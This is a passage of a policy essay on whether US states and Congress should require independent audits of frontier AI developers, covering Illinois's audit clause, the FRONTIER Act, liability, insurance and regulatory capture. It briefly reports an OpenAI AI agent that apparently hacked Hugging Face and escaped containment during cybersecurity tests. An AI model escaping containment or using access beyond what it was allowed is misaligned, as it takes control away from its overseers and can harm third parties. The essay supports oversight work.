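Governor Newsom now wants to go further. In September he signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of state-approved assessors, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In November, state officials recommended compulsory standards, independent verification during training, development and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading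 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would start no earlier than the Illinois audits do.

### Judgement and consequences without an auditor

Campaigners and journalists currently do much of the judging of AI companies. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, said that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 with its latest model releases. The group argued that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

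Outsiders are good at catching this kind of failure, because anyone can see that a document is missing. If OpenAI had published an assessment that misdescribed its own test results, the Midas Project would probably have had no way to find out. The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts has the same difficulty, because it bases companies' letter grades on public documents and on what the companies choose to put in the survey.

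California's attorney general has used a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, to investigate OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena can cover many of the records an auditor would want, but prosecutors normally send one because they already suspect something, whereas an annual audit needs no suspicion.

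The consequences vary widely in strength. A court can impose up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every 18 hours. Federal officials can do far more. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026. The department used an export-control directive, which has little to do with whether a developer has kept its safety promises.

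Reputation seems to motivate companies less than one might expect. In the transparency index, all five members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Customers who need a capable model may also have few alternatives with a better record, since no company in the July safety index scored above C+.

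### A pledge that Anthropic changed by itself

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with a commitment to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors did. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement.

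Anthropic was unusually open about the text of the change. Since version 2.2, it has published each revision of the policy with a comparison that marks every addition and deletion, which few developers do. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. For every material change, Zhu checked whether a reader of only the developer's own account of the revision would learn which commitment had changed and in what direction.

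In 64% of cases the reader would not. On a more lenient test, which accepts a vague mention of the type of commitment, the figure falls to 30%. Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less likely to identify these than changes that strengthened one. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the material independently, though repeated runs of the coding agreed closely.

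SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from promising less. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the new version can be weaker. California may also be enforcing Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording is close to the statute's, rather than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found that Anthropic publishes a list of changes to the compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list.

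An audit in late 2025 could have established facts that comparing texts cannot reveal. The auditor could have examined how close Anthropic's models were to triggering the pause required by the old pledge, and whether the necessary safeguards were ready. Later readers would then have known whether the company dropped a promise that was unlikely to take effect soon or one that was about to cost it money. The auditor could also have checked whether Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy.

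But a compliance audit would not have preserved the pledge. From the day version 3.0 took effect, an auditor would have measured Anthropic against the weaker text and could have given it a clean report. Only an adequacy assessment would have tested whether the new promise was good enough. The judgement Anthropic did receive was mild. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still gave it the highest overall grade.

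### Taking OpenAI to court after the event

OpenAI, Google and other leading developers face a growing number of wrongful-death suits, according to the Future of Life Institute. The plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. In one case, Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time.

A lawsuit like this can supply all three of Bovens's steps. The family's lawyers can demand internal documents, a court can decide whether OpenAI weakened its safeguards, and the company may have to pay damages. But the process began only after a death. An earlier audit of the safeguards could have recorded any changes to them, what OpenAI's tests and user complaints showed at the time, and how the company responded. The parties will now have to reconstruct much of this from old emails and logs.

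But the audit would have needed suitable criteria. An Illinois auditor will check compliance with rules about catastrophic risk, and a single user's suicide falls far below that threshold. Ordinary law currently does more about this kind of harm than the new frontier laws do, with or without an audit.

California's case against OpenAI comes closer to what a frontier audit would examine. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the Hugging Face hack on the company's lack of safeguards. Bonta sued in November, about four months after the hack. An auditor who visited OpenAI in the spring could have compared how it contained models during cybersecurity tests with what it had promised in its framework. If the two differed, OpenAI would have had a written warning before the escape. If OpenAI had promised nothing specific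 about containment, a compliance auditor might have found nothing wrong.

### How far liability reaches for very large harms

These cases support the argument that developers can be held accountable without audits. Liability and consumer law already apply to them, regardless of their revenue or how much computing they use, and legislators don't have to foresee each danger. The sums can also be much larger than the penalties in the frontier laws. The Future of Life Institute's report mentions a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, more than a hundred times the maximum Illinois penalty for a repeat violation.

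The threat of a lawsuit may encourage some voluntary audits. Under California's SB 813, an audit by a state-approved assessor is relevant to a developer's liability but doesn't settle it, according to Moses. A company could therefore use an audit in its defence, but could not rely on it for protection if it had been careless.

The reply is strongest for harms that happen often and affect identifiable people. Each case gives courts, insurers and companies new evidence, and a developer that loses one has a reason to fix the problem before the next. A catastrophe may have no earlier cases to learn from. Its victims might also struggle to prove what part the model played, especially if a criminal used it along with textbooks and a laboratory.

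Even a successful claim can't recover more than the company's assets and insurance. Suppose Northmoor's come to $5 billion, and each year its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but Northmoor's expected liability is at most $5 million, one-thousandth of the $5 billion it could pay. It would bear at most 1% of the risk it creates, so a safety measure that cost $20 million a year would look like a bad investment to its shareholders. The gap is smaller for a company as rich as Google, but a large enough disaster could exceed its assets too.

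Laws against false statements avoid part of this problem, because prosecutors don't have to wait for a disaster. If Northmoor falsely claims that it tested whether the version it released could help with biological weapons, California could sue the next day. But someone would first have to find out that the claim is false, and without an audit that would happen only if an employee spoke up or an official already had a reason to demand the logs.

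## The arguments for and against making audits compulsory

Northmoor could hire an auditor tomorrow without any law, and the auditor could discover that its claim was false. The case for a mandate therefore has to explain why developers would not buy enough audits of their own accord. It rests on four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot check a developer's safety claims without information that the developer keeps private.
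2. If a model causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on people other than the developer.
3. A developer that submits to scrutiny alone bears costs that its competitors avoid.
4. The developers with the most to hide can refuse a voluntary audit.

If all four hold, developers will buy fewer audits than the public would want, and those that most need one will go without.

Brundage and colleagues point out that readers of a published test result can rarely tell exactly how the developer ran the test, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Publishing more would help only up to a point, because some details should stay secret and others take an expert to interpret. These problems show that someone outside the company needs to see its records, but they don't by themselves show that the law must require such access.

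The evidence on competition is more mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but also describes pressure in the other direction. Many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Voluntary audits could spread in the same way, but job candidates can see that a company has hired an auditor much more easily than they can see whether the auditor was free to investigate. Amodei himself doesn't rely on this effect. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports his warning that a single company acting unsafely could endanger people even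 if most of the others operated safely.

In theory, market pressure could push even careless developers to volunteer for audits. If careful developers volunteered, customers might treat a refusal as a bad sign. This pressure works for risks that customers bear themselves. A bank that puts client data into a model will ask about security and may insist on an audit, but it has much less reason to ask whether a stranger could use the same model to make a pathogen.

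### A worked example of the incentive problem

Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of preventing a $1 billion harm. Its expected benefit to society is $100 million, 20 times its cost. The developer, however, counts only the part of the harm that it would pay for itself through damages, fines and lost business. If that part is 3%, or $30 million, the developer's expected gain from the audit is $3 million. It declines the audit because it would lose $2 million on average.

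If the courts made the developer bear 20% of the harm, its expected gain would be $20 million, and it would buy the audit without any mandate. The break-even share is 5%. In general, a developer gains from an audit when

s × p × H > C

where s is the share of the harm that the developer bears, p is the chance that the audit prevents the harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the audit. Society gains whenever p × H > C. With a 3% share, the developer would buy this audit only if it had more than a one-in-six chance of preventing the harm. Society would want it at anything above one in 200.

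Competition increases C, the audit's cost to the developer. Suppose the audit also delays a release by three weeks, during which rivals take $50 million of the developer's profit. The audit then costs the developer $55 million, which is too much for the audit to be worthwhile even if the developer bears 20% of the harm. Society loses much less than $50 million, because most of the customers the developer loses buy a similar product from a rival. If every developer faced the same delay, customers would have no one else to buy from, and the developer would keep most of the profit.

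| Share of the harm the developer bears | Expected gain from the audit | Does it buy a $5 million audit? | Does it buy if rivals also take $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3 million | No | No |
| 20% | $20 million | Yes | No |
| 100% | $100 million | Yes | Yes |

A legislature could reasonably want both liability and an audit mandate. Liability makes an audit more valuable to a developer, and a mandate that binds all developers reduces the competitive disadvantage of being audited.

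The 10% chance also depends on what happens after the audit. It might be the product of a 25% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, an 80% chance that the auditor finds it, and a 50% chance that the developer then fixes it in time. The audit would prevent twice as much harm if the developer always fixed what the auditor found in time, and none if it never did. A law that only requires companies to hire an auditor lets the developer decide whether to fix the flaw.

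### Liability and insurance as alternatives

Liability has the advantage of letting developers skip audits that aren't worth the money. If the audit in the example had only a 0.2% chance of preventing the harm, it would cost society $5 million for an expected benefit of $2 million. A developer with a 20% share would rightly refuse it, but a mandate would make the developer pay. However, the developer has to estimate that chance before the audit, and a company that has overlooked a flaw will probably underestimate it.

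How far legislators can raise the developer's share depends on the size of the harm. Northmoor has $5 billion in assets and insurance, so it could pay for a $1 billion harm in full. If it expects to pay only 3%, it must be because many victims would not sue or could not prove their case. Legislators could change that, for example by making the developer prove it had taken reasonable care.

If Northmoor caused a $500 billion catastrophe, it could pay only 1% of the damages, however easy the case was to prove. If an audit reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, society's expected gain would be $250 million, but Northmoor's would be at most $2.5 million, half the price of the audit. Liability is therefore a more convincing substitute for a mandate when the harm is serious but small enough for the company to pay for.

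Ordinary insurance does not solve this problem, because an insurer takes over only the liability that the developer already had. In the $1 billion example, the audit would save the insurer $3 million in expected claims, so it could discount the premium by up to that amount, and the developer would still decline the audit. This changes if the law requires cover that exceeds the company's assets. If Northmoor had to carry $50 billion of cover, an audit that reduced the risk of the larger catastrophe would save its insurer $25 million, and the insurer would have good reason to insist on one.

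In the nineteenth century, American insurers of steam boilers sent engineers to inspect the boilers they covered. Boilers exploded often enough for the insurers to learn what made them dangerous. AI insurers have no record of large disasters from which to calculate premiums. Brundage and colleagues count insurers among the outsiders who need better ways to verify that a developer's safeguards exist. Insurers may refuse to cover large AI disasters until somebody has audited the developer. But they could keep the auditor's report to themselves, which would leave the public and regulators no better informed.

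Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

A company's incentives depend heavily on whether compliance protects it from liability. If a clean audit report shielded Northmoor from lawsuits, the share of the harm it bears could fall from 20% to almost nothing, and it would have little reason to look for dangers outside the audit's scope. If victims could instead show a court that the auditor had warned Northmoor, ignoring the warning would become expensive.

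### Why large developers are asking for a mandate

Two companies that would be subject to an audit mandate have asked for one. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company supports only parts of the bill. It had previously backed state AI legislation but never a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

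OpenAI may also want other things from a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal that OpenAI published in June and found that it specified the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessing institutions that the rest of the scheme depended on.

Anthropic has called for stricter regulation over the year. In June, Amodei argued that transparency legislation was no longer enough and that frontier models should undergo rigorous testing and auditing, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the company's accompanying framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. In November, as Stanton reports,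 Amodei called for compulsory testing by government agencies or third parties they license. He would also require companies to give embedded evaluators nearly as much access as employees have, and would let the government block a model's release or its use inside the company.

These requests fit the incentive argument. A developer that would lose $50 million if it were the only one audited might accept a law that made its rivals submit to audits too. The requests also fit the less flattering explanation of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, used that term for Amodei's November plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that such rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Sacks added that the plan would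 not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

A rule can benefit both the company that proposes it and the public, so the company's motives cannot show which explanation is right. The important question is how the rule would affect smaller competitors.

### Protection of incumbents

Sacks is right that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $5 million audit takes 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million a year, but only 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical specialists that a complex certification process would require, and that start-ups and open-source developers would find the process much harder.

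The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The Illinois audit duty, like the main duties in California and New York, applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them higher compliance burdens. They may be right, because a start-up that hopes to grow past the threshold has to prepare its records in advance, and a large customer may demand the same audit from every supplier.

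The thresholds in the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act could exempt some of the best-funded newcomers from assessments of whether their safeguards are adequate. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research without having any revenue. Such a company would not count as a "very large" developer. King supports the bill but would change the test so that either high revenue or high spending was enough.

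The strength of Sacks's point about custom models depends on the threshold legislators set. A threshold of 10^26 operations leaves out most small models, while a lower one could include more of them. VandeHei and Allen point out that exempting small models also has a drawback. Safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Governor Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed California's first audit bill.

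Amodei answered similar criticism in August, saying that the effect of regulation "really depends" on what it consists of and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). An audit duty that applies only above a high revenue threshold is broadly consistent with that approach. It would still be harder on a company just above the threshold than on Google, but legislators could reduce the difference by requiring less of the smaller company's auditor.

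### The lack of settled standards

AI auditors have nothing comparable to the detailed rules that financial auditors use to decide what counts as revenue or debt. CDT observes that it is notoriously difficult to design evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most and how they might arise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing work on AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. If the law requires audits before this changes, two auditors could examine the same developer and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

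Part of the reply is that an auditor can check a specific promise without a general theory of AI risk. Northmoor's auditor needed only the test logs and a calendar to see that nobody had tested the released version. An adequacy assessment is harder because the assessor must judge how much safety is enough.

King proposes keeping technical standards out of the statute, since they would soon be out of date, and letting licensed assessors make the technical decisions under the Commerce Department's supervision. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The government would set the objectives, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of meeting them. There is a good case for sparing legislators the details. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political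 institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

An audit mandate still needs detailed rules, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Illinois is poorly placed to write them. The Illinois Act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives no state agency explicit authority to define these in rules. Bullock considers the audit clauses well designed and attributes the problem to the state's limited capacity to run such a complex programme. A federal agency could set minimum requirements for audits and revoke the licences of auditors who failed to meet them.

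Waiting for standards to mature before requiring audits is a problem because auditors learn mostly by auditing, and few developers have so far let them. Brundage and colleagues note that, in many industries, rigorous outside oversight began only after a major disaster. A modest compliance audit now would at least show which of developers' promises auditors cannot check.

### Cost and delay

The auditor's fee may be a small part of an audit's cost, because employees also have to find records and answer questions. These are often the same employees who would otherwise be working on safety. Brundage and colleagues accept that deeper audits cost more. Many developers worry more about delay. If an auditor held up every new model for six weeks, useful products would arrive late along with dangerous ones, and developers in countries that don't require audits could catch up.

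An annual compliance audit avoids most of the delay because the auditor reviews the past year while the company carries on. King compares it to a professor skimming an essay to check that the student has answered the question. Judging whether the essay's argument is sound takes much longer, and the FRONTIER Act would require that deeper kind of audit only for very large developers.

Audits might speed up the use of AI in some settings. Brundage and colleagues argue that doubts about whether a system is trustworthy can discourage people from using it where it would do good. A hospital that hesitates to adopt a model might go ahead after reading a credible audit report.

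But compliance audits cause little delay because they come too late to stop a bad release. Because the testing Amodei wants could stop a bad release, it would also sometimes delay a good one. Stanton reports that Amodei would rely on export controls on chips and better protection of model weights to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones. Whether these measures would make up for lost time depends on how well they work and how long the tests take.

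### Leaks of secrets

An auditor who reads a developer's security plans learns information that competitors and foreign intelligence services would want. A mandate increases the risk of a leak because every large developer needs an auditor, and one firm may audit several rivals, so a single break-in there could expose them all.

Companies already take comparable risks when they have to. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. A developer can restrict the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, who see it on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. It might also use AI to summarise documents that are too sensitive to share.

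The comparison with financial audits is imperfect, since leaked accounts may embarrass a company, but someone who steals a model's weights can run the model, and nobody can take the weights back. But an auditor can do a lot without holding a copy of the weights, and Northmoor's auditor, for example, needed only three dates.

### False assurance

A poor audit can be worse than none. Suppose the auditor's work reduces the chance of a $1 billion harm by one percentage point, but hospitals and power companies rely on the model more heavily because of the clean report, and this raises the chance by two points. The audit would then add $10 million to the expected harm, on top of its $5 million cost.

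Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, doubts that outside monitoring has much effect on its own. In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, arguing that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the longer article *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that the pursuit of profit will determine how the technology develops unless regulation changes the incentives, and that Anthropic is preparing to go public while it warns about a commercial race.

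This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary audits, but a legislature can answer it by attaching penalties to compulsory ones, though legislators do not always do so. Bullock found that the federal discussion draft of June 2026 would have penalised a developer for failing to hire an auditor or to hand over records. It was less clear whether a developer that did both would have had to act on the auditor's recommendations. If not, the chance of a repair in the worked example would not change.

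Bullock also expects auditors who depend on developers for fees to compete, by default, to cause their clients the least trouble. A mandate without checks on auditors could therefore produce many clean reports of little value.

To reduce misunderstanding, Brundage and colleagues propose giving every audit one of four assurance levels, which would show how much the auditor had relied on the company's own statements. They recommend the lowest level, roughly the best of current practice, as the starting point for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even an honest and competent auditor therefore cannot yet assure readers that the developer did not seriously deceive it. Stating this limit plainly on the audit's label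 would be useful if readers paid attention to it.

### Conflicting state rules

If several states required different audits, a developer might have to prepare a separate set of records for each. King warns that if the rules contradicted one another, the developer might have to build separate products for different states or withdraw from some of them.

Conflict between state audit rules is so far mostly a prediction. Only Illinois requires an audit, and Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the Illinois, California and New York laws as substantially identical. CSIS found that the most ambitious state bills had failed to gain support, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. States that copy what companies already do are unlikely to pass laws that seriously conflict. If New York's S10373 passed, a developer would have to satisfy two states' audit rules,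 but both auditors would check whether it had followed its own framework, so much of the work would overlap.

King and Bullock both favour a federal audit regime, and differ mainly over what states should give up for it. King considers the preemption in the July FRONTIER Act well judged. Bullock wrote about the earlier draft, and thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws on AI development so broadly. According to King, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states also signed a letter against that preemption clause. Bullock would accept narrower preemption, in which strong federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents replaced state rules on those subjects. King reports that Bullock later called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

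In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies would face some duplication, but the public would have some protection if the federal agency did its job badly. That is a realistic concern. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the federal scheme, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety.

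### Transparency or government testing alone

Transparency laws cost developers less than audits do, and anyone can read what developers publish. But a company can comply while disclosing very little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which satisfies California's SB 53 with a framework that describes its safeguards only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI write a better one.

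A compliance audit would not solve this problem either, and might reward vague frameworks, because a company that makes fewer commitments has fewer to break. To get stronger commitments from xAI, a legislature would have to set a minimum standard for frameworks or require an adequacy assessment.

The case for government testing is stronger. Officials do not depend on the developer for fees, and they may have classified knowledge about weapons that no private auditor could obtain. Bullock argues that if AI becomes a grave threat to national security, the federal government, which has far more expertise and money than any state, will have to do any serious regulating. Bullock also argues that it cannot build the necessary skills in a few months.

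Other supporters of audits want a smaller role for government. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that develops tests for advanced models, so that it can supply shared methods rather than regulate. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that the public does not have to rely entirely on the government's expertise, capacity and speed.

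Tests measure what Northmoor's model can do, whoever runs them, but they don't measure whether Northmoor kept its promises. To check that, the government would need access to the company's records, and would then be carrying out an audit itself.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

People who disagree about a mandate often disagree about how dangerous AI is. Sacks thinks the fears have become "a panic" and that developers should be responsible for making their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His claim about the fears is partly factual. Two people can care equally about victims and innovation and still disagree about the audit in the example, which costs $5 million and might prevent a $1 billion harm. Someone who puts the chance that it does at one in 1,000 should oppose it, because its expected benefit is $1 million.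 Someone who puts the chance at one in 100 should support it, because the expected benefit is $10 million.

Several of the other disputes are also factual. Researchers could measure what audits cost companies of different sizes, how often auditors leak information and how often developers fix the problems that auditors find. The first Illinois audits should provide some of this evidence. They will provide much less evidence about how many catastrophes audits prevent, because catastrophes are too rare for researchers to measure the effect.

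Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose compulsory testing would delay a useful medical model by a month and reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000. Some people would accept the delay, while others would put the patients who need the model now ahead of a small chance of preventing an enormous loss. People may also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Amodei's comparison with aircraft and drugs suggests that a developer should have to show that a model is safe before selling it, while someone who thinks developers should be free to innovate by default would expect the government to show that the model is dangerous before interfering.

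Preemption is a question of political principle as well as cost, since people who agree on what a good audit looks like can still disagree about whether Illinois should be able to require one of a company in San Francisco.

The charge of regulatory capture combines a prediction that compulsory audits will hurt start-ups with a judgement that this harm would outweigh the benefits. Someone could accept Sacks's prediction and still support the audits because they prefer a few well-checked AI companies to many unchecked ones.

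## What the auditor is asked to check

How well an audit checks a company depends on what the auditor has to find out. An auditor might ask whether the developer kept its promises, whether those promises were good enough, or whether the model is safe. The answers can differ, because a careful company can keep every promise in a poor framework, and a model can happen to be harmless even though its developer was careless.

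A compliance auditor mostly needs to read test logs, approval forms and emails well, while an adequacy assessor has to understand weapons or cyberattacks. In model testing, the auditor runs evaluations and compares the results with a threshold for dangerous behaviour. This gives the most direct evidence about one version of a model, but gives little evidence of how the company will treat the next version.

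### The Illinois clause

The Illinois General Assembly requires a compliance audit but limited it to "the requirements of this Section", meaning the part of the Act on frameworks and transparency reports. Skadden describes the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations, but the duties to report safety incidents, disclose owners and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. If Northmoor reported an incident after three weeks instead of within the required 72 hours, its auditor could still give it a clean report.

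A federal law can stand in for the Illinois Act only if it requires audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting. That is more than the Act requires of its own auditors, who look at incidents only indirectly, by checking whether the developer followed the incident procedure in its framework.

The auditor still has many requirements to check. Besides following its framework, a large developer must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses in-house. With each new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has reason to compare the published summary of a test with the full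 results. That comparison may be the most useful part of the audit for outsiders, who can't make it themselves.

The auditor then has to say whether the developer "substantially complied", a term the Act does not define. Suppose Northmoor kept 39 of its 40 promises and broke the one about testing for biological weapons. An auditor who counted promises might find substantial compliance, but one who considered their importance would not. Financial auditors handle this problem by asking whether an error is material, meaning that it could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. The Illinois auditor must also describe "material deviations", but the Act does not say whose decisions matter. The attorney general has more freedom, because the penalty clause covers any failure to follow the developer's own framework. A company could therefore receive a favourable audit report and still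 face a penalty.

The report must also include a detailed assessment of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure that staff follow its rules. At Northmoor, one such control might be a release system that blocks a model's publication until a named manager has confirmed that testers examined the final version. The auditor also has to consider whether the senior people responsible have real authority, such as whether the head of safety can stop a release or only object to it. A company with weak controls may have kept its promises this year only because nobody was in a hurry, and could break them when a release is urgent.

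These checks do not show whether the framework is any good. The Act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. One subject is how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release. The auditor checks that Northmoor held this review, but does not have to test the model or check that the review reached a sensible conclusion.

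### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives bill of July 2026 contains a similar but narrower compliance audit. The auditor would check compliance only with the developer's framework, whereas the Illinois audit also covers the other duties in the same section. Northmoor's transparency reports would fall outside the audit unless its framework covered them. However, the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, so a framework as brief as xAI's might no longer be enough.

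King, writing in Policy Gradients, describes this audit as certifying compliance with "a chosen framework", and the developer would still do much of the choosing. For very large developers, the bill would add an adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the IVO would assess the framework, the company's governance, its monitoring of risks, and its measures to reduce them. The IVO would also cover risks from models the company uses only in-house, and its report would have to identify any deficiencies and recommend corrections.

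The IVO would also judge whether the developer had followed its framework. Very large developers would still need the yearly compliance audit, so two outside bodies could report on the same question and disagree.

| Subject | Illinois: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: yearly compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer followed its framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
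| Internal controls | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of governance |
| Transparency reports | Yes | Only if the framework covers them | Not specifically |
| Whether the developer reported incidents on time | No | No | Not specifically |
| Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | No | No | Yes |
| The auditor's own tests of the model | Not required | Not required | Depends on the IVO's approved methods |

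Trahan's revised bill still relies on IVOs but, as Hashim and colleagues report, sets no binding federal safety standards. The assessors would presumably still have to decide for themselves what counts as safe enough.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

The July bill does offer the IVO a test. A developer's safeguards must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would have to consider how likely the benefits and the catastrophes are, and how large. In its simplest form, a model passes if

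B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do.

Suppose a very large developer's model is worth $20 billion a year to society and might cause a catastrophe costing $500 billion. The model passes the test if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below 4%. A model with a 3% chance would pass, since its expected harm is $15 billion a year. Over ten years, however, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 26%. Many people would reject that gamble even though the benefits are larger on average. The test also allows more risk as a model becomes more useful.

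Assessors would struggle to agree on the yearly chance of a catastrophe because there are no past ones to go by. An assessor who put it at 0.1% would find the benefits 40 times as large as the expected harm, while one who put it at 10% would find the expected harm two and a half times as large as the benefits.

The benefits are hard to estimate too. The bill does not specify whether to compare the model with no model or with the next best one. If customers could switch to a rival's model that was almost as good, withdrawing this one might cost society only $1 billion a year. The highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe would then fall from 4% to 0.2%. The people best placed to forecast a model's benefits work for the developer and want to sell it, while an assessor who knows about pathogens may know little about productivity. Someone would also have to decide how many deaths a given amount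 of economic growth could outweigh.

A more practical flaw is that the test compares total benefits with total risks and does not measure what one more safeguard would achieve. Suppose the model in the example has a 1% yearly chance of causing the catastrophe, so the expected harm is $5 billion and the model passes easily. A safeguard costing $20 million would halve the risk and save $2.5 billion on average. It is plainly worth buying, but the bill's definition would not require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The IVO's recommendations would not have to include it either, because they would cover the corrections necessary to reach an acceptable level of risk, which this model has already reached.

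It is hard to avoid weighing risks against benefits. An assessor who had to rule out all catastrophic risk could hardly approve any powerful model, and a fixed limit on risk would treat a model that helped to develop vaccines the same as one that wrote advertisements. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have clinical trials that measure both. In practice, an IVO might well skip this weighing and ask whether the company's safeguards match what specialists recommend for a model with those abilities. The department could support this approach in its minimum requirements, for example by naming safeguards that a developer must have once a model passes a certain test.

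### A weak test that the company runs faithfully

Suppose Northmoor learns from its first audit and now tests the exact version it releases. In its framework, it promises to ask each new model 100 multiple-choice questions from biology textbooks, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 95 correctly. Its next model answers 88 correctly, and Northmoor releases it without extra safeguards.

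A compliance auditor would report that Northmoor ran the promised test on the right version, applied its threshold correctly and described the result accurately. Northmoor has substantially complied, with no material deviations. In Illinois, the auditor's recommendations concern the policies and processes for ensuring compliance, and Northmoor's are working well. The auditor could add that the test looks weak, but the law does not require the auditor to say so.

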